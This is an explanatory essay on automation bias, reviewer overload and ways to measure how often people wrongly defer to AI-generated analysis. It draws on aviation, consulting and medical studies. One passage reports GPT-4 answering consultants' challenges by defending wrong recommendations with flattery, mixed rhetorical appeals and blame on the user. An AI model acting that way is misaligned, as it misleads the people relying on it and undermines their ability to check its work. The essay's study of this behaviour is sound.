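# Automation bias and verification capacity in organisations that use AI-generated analysis

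## What automation bias and verification capacity are

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Verification capacity is the time that people competent to check such output can spend doing so properly. Both became practical concerns for ordinary organisations once generative AI (software that produces text, code and images on request) began to write the reports, forecasts and legal drafts that people act on.

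Suppose a purchasing manager has twenty minutes before a meeting on whether to renew a supplier's contract. An AI system has written a six-page briefing from the contract files and some market data. The briefing is clearly written, cites eleven documents, and recommends renewal. But its price comparison uses a rival supplier's prices from the previous year, and it leaves out a clause that lets the company withdraw without penalty until Friday. The manager can read the briefing in ten minutes, but going through the eleven documents would take most of an afternoon.

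If the manager renews because of the outdated price, they make a commission error, which means acting on wrong output from the system. If they let Friday pass because the briefing didn't mention the clause, they make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not point it out. These errors need different checks, since a reviewer can catch the outdated price by checking what the briefing says but has to open the contract to find the clause.

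Complacency, a related term from aviation research, means watching a system less closely than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

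### Origins in the cockpit

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, set out the idea of automation bias in 1996. By then, airliners carried computers that planned routes, navigated and detected faults. The industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that the computers would also create a new kind of error.

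*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer showed professional pilots a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer's statement that they checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

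In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss just as much without a computer's help. Aviation Today called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without such help. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed the action to take.

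The aid displayed nothing on six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. Students could catch an error without any expertise by glancing at another part of the same screen.

Skitka reports in *Automation* that students without the aid missed 3% of the six events that the aid did not flag, while students with the aid missed 41%, or an average of 2.44 out of six. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, or an average of 3.92 out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

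The aid still improved overall accuracy. Across all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided group 83.7, because the aid helped so much on the 88 ordinary events. But the aid itself was right 88% of the time, so the aided students were only about as accurate as the aid they were monitoring. Their modest trust in it did not protect them from its errors. They estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was 94% reliable in announcing events and 94% reliable in the directives it gave.

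The students used a desktop simulator, and the experimenters had planted the errors, so the setting was very different from a purchasing department. But the pattern has also appeared with newer technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

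### When following a system is justified

Following a system is often the right thing to do, as the aided students' higher total illustrates. Whether it was right in a given case depends on whether the system was correct and what the person did.

| | Person follows the system | Person rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Justified reliance | Under-reliance: a correct answer goes to waste |
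| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance: an error gets through | Justified rejection |

Commission errors are cases of over-reliance. Omission errors are too, if one treats a system's silence as a report that nothing is wrong.

A high rate of agreement with the system does not show that people rely on it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without exercising any judgement. It also helps to know what the person thought beforehand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one, since choosing between identical recommendations shows nothing about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter and counts over-reliance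 only where the person started with the right answer and then switched to the wrong one.

The purchasing manager had not formed an opinion of the contract before opening the briefing, so nobody can say afterwards whether the briefing changed the manager's mind. One remedy is cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before accepting advice, such as writing down their own answer first. The written answer also provides a record to compare with the final decision.

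Judging reliance by its results can be unfair. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine a task on which a person has historically been right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the system has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge the person's strategy, and they consider reliance appropriate when the person could expect the system to outperform them.

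That standard suits someone who only wants the best available answer better than it suits a reviewer. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a person who defers on the basis of past performance alone can never make the human-AI pair more accurate than the system by itself. Such deference may be perfectly justified, but it doesn't provide the added accuracy that an organisation pays a reviewer for.

### Verification and the time available for it

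Verification means using evidence outside an output to establish that the output is correct enough to act on. If a briefing states a rival's price, comparing that price with the rival's current price list counts as verification, but reading the briefing twice and finding it coherent does not.

The effort needed to check an AI system's output varies widely. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding the path might have taken a person a long time, but tracing it takes moments. If the system instead classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced the classification, the person still has to read the whole review to tell whether the classification is right. In both tasks, the person also needs to know enough to recognise a correct answer.

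Verification capacity is the number of hours per period that people competent to check AI-generated analysis can spend checking it at the required depth. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team's work as a queue and defines capacity as the attention of its scarce reviewers, often a few senior staff or specialists. Headcount overstates this capacity, since a company with 400 employees may have only three who would notice that a tariff in a briefing was out of date.

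The checking load is the number of outputs per period multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs. If a department goes from ten briefings a week to forty and each needs an hour's checking, the load rises from ten hours to forty, but the three people who know the tariffs have no more time than before. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, describes the same imbalance in economic terms. Execution produces a first version of some work, and evaluation judges whether it is correct and fit for use. Cheaper execution can raise the volume of work at once, while the number of human evaluators is fixed in the short run. The share of work that gets checked falls when checking takes human judgement and reviewers are already fully occupied, but it need not fall when software can do the checking mechanically, as with some tests of code.

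*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development, observes that companies often budget for AI licences before the capacity to verify the resulting changes. It compares this to adding machines upstream in a factory without adding inspectors.

### What generative AI changes

The cockpit aid gave short directives that were plainly right or wrong, and much of the later research kept to that format. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the studies of AI advice that multiplied from around 2020 typically used systems that predict a single label. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of generative AI face long text or code that often has no single correct answer to check against. Even if every figure in a briefing is accurate, the recommendation can be poor because of what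 the system left out or how it weighed the options. The manager may also accept the supplier history, doubt the price and ignore the recommendation, so the table of reliance is easier to apply to single claims than to a whole document.

Appearance has also become a poorer guide to quality. A hurried human analyst tends to leave signs of haste, such as an unfinished section or a total that does not match its column. Generative AI can make unsound work look as polished as sound work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

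Producing another briefing now takes almost no human effort, but checking it takes as long as it ever did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating work as falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. It predicts that organisations under competitive pressure will deploy unverified work rather than slow down. This prediction is theoretical but plausible.

AI systems have improved very quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, leading systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Errors are now uncommon on many kinds of work, and those that remain are less likely to be obvious.

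If one briefing in fifty contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads ten a week will encounter one about every five weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and concludes that highly accurate output can be harder to verify. The benefit of accuracy also depends heavily on how much more work arrives. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the number of applications had stayed the same, harmful approvals would have fallen by half.

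### How overload and deference reinforce each other

When there is more work than time to check it, the checks get shorter. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this happens even when reviewers are entirely rational. Each hour spent on one draft delays everything else in the queue, so as the queue grows, reviewers let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spend less time on the risky ones they open. Some of the errors they miss reach a decision, a client or later work, and these are called escaped errors. The human time spent correcting them is called rework, and much of it falls on the same reviewers.

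Verification capacity can also shrink through deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a system does the work that builds it. Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

When reviewers defer to AI output, the shortened checks are hard to detect. A reviewer who has two minutes for a document and finds it convincing will approve it, as will one who spends an hour and finds it sound, and the log shows the same approval for both. Many organisations rely on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses software teams that kept such an approval step while AI generated large volumes of code, and notes that the volume of code does not show how deep the reviews went or whether they changed any outcome.

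An approval rate of 98% can mean that the drafts are excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading them. The detection rate, which is the share of errors in the reviewed material that reviewers find, distinguishes the two cases. Nobody knows how many errors a real batch of briefings contains, so to measure the detection rate an organisation usually has to plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers find.

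## Why people accept wrong analysis that is well presented

A diligent, competent reviewer can still miss a planted error. Other work may have distracted them, confident writing may have reassured them, or they may have read the recommendation before forming their own view. They may also have had good reason to trust the system. The cause matters because a remedy for distraction may not help a reviewer who read every line and believed it.

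### Attention goes where people expect trouble

A purchasing manager who has read thirty sound briefings from the same system will probably skim the thirty-first and spend the time on a supplier who keeps delivering late. This is a sensible use of time unless the thirty-first briefing is wrong. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias, which researchers had treated mainly as a flaw in decision-making, also depends on attention, as complacency does. A person may fail to take in a contradicting gauge or document even when it is in front of them.

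They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The students in Skitka's study deferred to the aid despite a warning. An email asking staff to check AI output more carefully is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

Rare errors also make wrong analysis easier to accept, because most suspicions turn out to be unfounded. Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 80% of the wrong briefings and 10% of the right ones. If 20 briefings in 100 are wrong, the reviewer will investigate 24 and find an error in 16 of them. If only two in 100 are wrong, the same reviewer will investigate about 11 and find an error in one or two. After enough fruitless investigations, many people would start to ignore mild suspicions. That would fit the finding that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.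 The share of errors caught can therefore fall as a system improves, even if fewer errors get through in total.

### Long and fluent explanations raise confidence

Readers who cannot easily check a claim must judge it mostly by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge answers this way. They gave 301 people 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers deliberately included questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right.

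The researchers scored participants on how often they were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%, and perfect judgement 100%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%. The probabilities that the models computed internally for their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so these probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

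In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, a difference that could be due to chance.

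Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" made participants markedly less confident, so people do respond to explicit doubt in a system's output.

Most of the participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. They chose the same answer as the model on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An experienced buyer reading about tariffs would have more knowledge to judge the analysis with. The models are also several generations old, but the effect of length depends more on readers than on models, and there is no obvious reason why readers would have changed.

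Spending longer on a judgement may not help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people decided whether claims were true after reading retrieved evidence, a model's explanation or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. The time they took barely correlated with their accuracy (about 0.1). Among those who had only the model's explanation, judgements that took longer were less accurate, perhaps because difficult claims took longer.

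A written justification can also sway experienced evaluators. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 submissions to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked without AI, some received only a recommendation to pass or reject, and the rest received a recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make the decisions more accurate. The researchers judged accuracy against the opinions of four human experts, which is a weaker standard than a known fact because experts can reasonably disagree about whether an idea is promising.

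### A first answer influences later ones

Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure or answer to pull later estimates towards it. A manager who reads "renew" at the top of a briefing may ask whether the reasons for renewing are good enough but never consider the case for leaving. Writing down one's own answer before reading the briefing makes any such influence visible but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

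In an experiment reported in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT on their own, and everyone submitted a revised forecast. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20.

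A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' forecasts had become more accurate after revision. The ChatGPT users had also become more likely to forecast a price to the cent, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

The executives already had their own figure, yet they revised it in the wrong direction. The chart may have misled both them and the software. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extend recent trends in share prices too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. A forecast that continues a rising line looks reasonable to a reader who has just seen the line rise, so intuition is a poor check on it.

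However, one share over one month is a weak test. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the more optimistic group would have looked right. The ChatGPT model also had no live market data, which many current systems can look up.

### Experiments with a secretly unreliable assistant

The largest set of experiments on the question concerns errors that agree with intuition. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

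Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. Most participants could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short rationale each time. Participants could question the assistant as much as they liked, ignore it or overrule it.

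In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the assistant. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the assistant 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved in the first experiment and in the third, which added payment and feedback for one group.

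| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Third experiment, ordinary conditions** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Third experiment, payment and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and a faulty one lowered it by about 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

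The 80% figure makes the assistant look more harmful than it was. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the assistant's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake by themselves. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, and it is smaller than the gain from correct answers. Averaged across the two results, people whose assistant was wrong about half the time solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without one.

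The assistant also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Shaw and Nave attribute these results to what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Neither the rarity of errors nor the effort of checking can explain the results, because about half of the assistant's answers were wrong and a participant could test an answer with a little arithmetic.

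To estimate how common surrender was, Shaw and Nave pooled the cases in which people had consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People followed it in 73% of these cases, overruled it and found the right answer in 20%, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%. Shaw and Nave count every case in which people followed the assistant as surrender. This seems too generous to their theory, because it requires guessing people's reasoning from their answers. Someone who worked through the puzzle, arrived at the intuitive answer and then saw the assistant confirm it would also be counted, although they had done some thinking.

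People who trusted AI more were more affected by whether the assistant was right. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less affected, as were those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving 228 of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, 47% of people with unlimited time answered correctly, compared with 33% of those with the time limit. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the assistant was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People with the time limit and a correct assistant therefore still did better than people with unlimited time and no assistant. Part of the drop came from people who ran out of time, since the experimenters marked missing answers as wrong.

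In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, these participants overruled it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become more selective about when to trust it.

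Participants still followed most of the wrong answers they saw. With a faulty assistant they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve alone. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it does not show which of the two helped.

### From puzzles to office work

Puzzles suit this kind of experiment because each has one right answer and the experimenters can decide at random when the assistant will be wrong. It is therefore safe to say that the wrong answers caused the loss of accuracy. The puzzles were also unusually easy to check because they involved no documents or specialist knowledge. If people let errors through under those conditions, making checks quick will not be enough to stop errors in an office.

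The percentages do not apply directly to office work. An office reviewer usually sees a system that is wrong much less than half the time, and its errors won't always match the reviewer's intuition. The reviewer may also know the subject well, have to answer for the decision, and use the same system every day for a year. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that a single session can't show how trust changes with experience. Any of these differences could make deference more or less common.

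The improvement in the third experiment is especially hard to reproduce at work because participants learned within seconds whether they had been right. A purchasing manager who renews the wrong contract may not find out for eight months, if at all.

The puzzles also provide little evidence about how people judge analysis that has no single right answer. A participant who thinks of the correct price for the ball can be certain of it, but a manager who doubts a recommendation to renew has to weigh price, quality and the trouble of switching, and may still be unsure whether the system was wrong.

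### Consultants who used GPT-4

In May and June 2023, 373 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted a business case that the experimenters had chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. They had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. Taking part counted towards their annual bonuses, and the best performers received special recognition.

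The consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand than those who worked without it, but graders rated the notes written with GPT-4 as more coherent. The recommendation in such a note is therefore more likely to be wrong, while the writing gives the reader less cause to doubt it.

The consultants were capable and had a professional reason to do well, so lack of ability or motivation is not a convincing explanation. Another group of consultants in the experiment worked on product ideas for a footwear company, and GPT-4 improved their results.

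In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a related study of what happened when consultants tried to question GPT-4. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues logged the conversations of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees working with the model on a clothing-brand case. In many of the 4,339 prompts, the consultants asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

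When consultants challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it further, even when it was wrong. At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, its replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some replies called an error minor or blamed the consultant for not supplying the data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

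Asking an AI system to defend its answer does not verify the answer, because the defence comes from the same source. If a purchasing manager asks the system whether a rival's price it quoted is current, a confident "yes" adds very little evidence that it is.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education, has criticised the study for relying on a 2023 model. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer, and says a business student might defend their approach to a professor in the same way. This objection has some force, since defending an answer is a fault only if the answer is bad. Sorting the model's replies by rhetorical type also does not show how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Still, a reviewer who asks a model for a correction and gets only persuasion learns little about whether the answer is right.

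Both groups of consultants used a model that newer models have long surpassed, so the results are mainly of historical interest as measurements of AI. A current system might solve the clothing case easily, and it might respond differently to a challenge because developers can change how a model argues.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were with 76,977 people across 707 political issues. They found that post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds, could increase persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the instructions by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The study covered political opinions rather than supplier contracts, but the result gives buyers of AI software good reason to test how a particular product responds when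 a user doubts its answer.

Models newer than GPT-4 have also been persuasive. In a quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, persuaded people more effectively than humans who could earn bonuses for success. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, summarised the experiment.

A more recent study based on students' own accounts, *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (November 2026), describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then relied on it even more. One student used AI for the parts of a project they had never attempted, including the database. The AI changed so many things at once that the student found it "difficult to know" whether it was on the right track, and the software never worked as intended.

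Such accounts cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that a lack of knowledge can reinforce itself, because people hand over the work they understand least, which leaves them with even less basis for judging it.

### When deference is reasonable

Much of the deference in these experiments may have been sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best policy when a system is statistically better than the person using it. Suppose an AI system's analyses are right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone would be right 80% of the time. Over 100 cases, following the system produces five errors, while relying on the reviewer's judgement produces twenty.

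A reviewer's disagreement with the system is not enough reason to overrule it. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, the system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100 on average. A reviewer who overruled the system in all 23 would correct four errors and introduce 19.

A reviewer can often see something about a particular case that the average error rate does not reflect. Suppose that 5% of analyses are wrong, and that a warning sign, such as a price comparison based on last year's list, appears in 40% of wrong analyses and 4% of right ones. Out of 1,000 analyses, the sign will appear in 20 of the 50 wrong ones and 38 of the 950 right ones. So 20 of the 58 analyses with the sign are wrong, which is about 34%, compared with 5% of all analyses.

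The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of an error start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19, a probability of 10 in 29. A second sign of equal strength, if independent of the first, would raise the odds to 100 to 19 and the probability to 84%.

An analysis with a 34% risk of error is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the reviewer should investigate it before rejecting it. Suppose an investigation takes two hours and always finds any error, while a missed error causes twenty hours of rework. At a 5% risk, skipping the investigation leads to one hour of rework on average, which is less time than the investigation takes. At 34%, the average is nearly seven hours. The manager can therefore reasonably accept an ordinary briefing but should check the documents behind the one with the old price list.

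On this argument, the mistake is missing a sign that this case was different, rather than deferring in the first place. Distraction makes such signs easy to miss, and a long, fluent explanation can make a reader feel no need to look for them.

A vague sense that something is off is rarely a strong enough sign of an error. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had only the text of an explanation to judge by, and they doubted wrong answers barely more than right ones. A reviewer is more likely to find a strong sign by comparing the output with something outside it, such as the date on a source or a delivery problem they remember.

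The case for deferring to the system also depends on knowing how accurate it is at the specific task. GPT-4 helped consultants develop product ideas but misled them about clothing brands, though both tasks were ordinary consulting work. Someone who had seen it do well on the first task might have estimated that it was 95% accurate and assumed the same for the second, where following it was a mistake.

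## Measuring how often reviewers defer wrongly

Whether deference is reasonable depends on how often the system is right and how often reviewers notice when it is wrong. Most organisations know neither figure and usually have only a log of approvals.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose three departments each receive 400 AI-written briefings in a quarter and approve 380 of them. All three report an approval rate of 95%.

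| | Wrong briefings received | Wrong briefings rejected | Sound briefings rejected | Wrong briefings approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Department A** | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Department B** | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| **Department C** | 20 | 1 | 19 | 19 |

Reviewers in department A caught every error. Department B has a much worse AI system, and its reviewers missed three quarters of the system's errors. Department C's reviewers did no better than if they had picked 20 briefings at random.

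The approval rate depends on three quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong (e), the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject (d), and the share of sound outputs that they reject (f).

Approval rate = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × (1 − f)

One known figure is not enough to work out three unknown ones. A fall in approvals from 95% to 90% is just as ambiguous, because the system may have got worse or the reviewers may have become stricter.

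If each wrong output contains one error, d is the detection rate. The rate at which reviewers wrongly reject output is f. An organisation needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

### Counting changes of mind

A low detection rate shows that errors get through, but not that deference is the cause, because reviewers might lack the knowledge to spot the errors whoever wrote the briefing. To measure deference, an organisation has to know what reviewers thought before they saw the AI's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes from right to wrong as well as the corrections.

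Suppose a company's buyers write down "renew" or "leave" for 200 contracts before opening the briefings, and the company later establishes which choice was right. The buyers' first answers match the AI's recommendation in 120 cases and differ in 80. This is what happens in the 80:

| | Buyer switches to the AI's answer | Buyer keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer right, AI wrong (30 cases)** | 12 | 18 |
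| **Buyer wrong, AI right (50 cases)** | 40 | 10 |

The AI helped overall, correcting 40 decisions and spoiling 12. But buyers who had been right accepted a wrong recommendation 40% of the time (12 of 30), while buyers who had been wrong accepted a correct one 80% of the time (40 of 50). Researchers often report the share of people who keep a right answer, here 60%, instead of the share who give it up. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the 60% figure relative positive self-reliance and the 80% figure relative positive AI reliance.

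The same paper defines two cruder measures. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer, here 52 of 80, or 65%. It includes both good and bad switches. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. If the buyers keep every answer they already shared with the AI, it is 172 of 200, or 86%, but 120 of those 172 matches are cases where they agreed with the AI from the start.

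Percentages of this kind need a stated denominator. The 12 harmful switches are 6% of all the contracts, 15% of the disagreements and 40% of the cases in which a harmful switch was possible. Only the 40% figure measures how often a buyer who is right defers to a system that is wrong.

Counting only how often reviewers switch to wrong AI advice can make a bad remedy look good, because the remedy may also make them reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some participants saw a warning, highlighting on uncertain words, or advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally made people reject more good advice too. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more when they had chosen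 wrongly between their own answer and the AI's, so their confidence could not replace a count of these errors.

Having people record an answer before seeing the AI's is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Bo and colleagues chose this method partly because participants who see advice immediately may not engage with the question, which can inflate over-reliance. In an office where people normally open the briefing first, the test may therefore understate how much they defer. It also misses cases in which the buyer and the AI make the same mistake, because the buyer's answer doesn't change.

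For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a manager expects a contract to cost $100,000, the AI forecasts $140,000 and the manager settles on $120,000, the weight is 20,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the forecast, and 1 means the manager adopted it. The weight measures how much the forecast influenced the manager, but the manager still needs the actual cost to know whether that influence improved the estimate.

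### Doctors who received wrong advice

We can learn little about professionals from most research that uses such measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. Medicine is the main exception, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, using ordinary reference materials and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

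Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

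These averages probably understate the effect of bad advice. They cover all six patients, but only three had flawed recommendations. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after training. It cannot show whether training helped, because all of them had received it. No group worked without AI, so the trial also cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, examines nudges as a remedy.

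Experience gives some protection against deferring wrongly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

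Neither of these experiments recorded a first answer for each case, so they cannot show how often reviewers changed their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did record first answers. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

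The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of genetic test. Of the 560 estimates the experts made with AI, 38 had changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction, and 29 from wrong to right in line with a correct one.

By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it made the experts more accurate on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results can be true because the count includes only changes that cross the threshold. If the true figure is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% has become much more accurate but is not counted. If the true figure is 26%, an expert who moves from 27% to 24% has barely changed but is counted as a new error.

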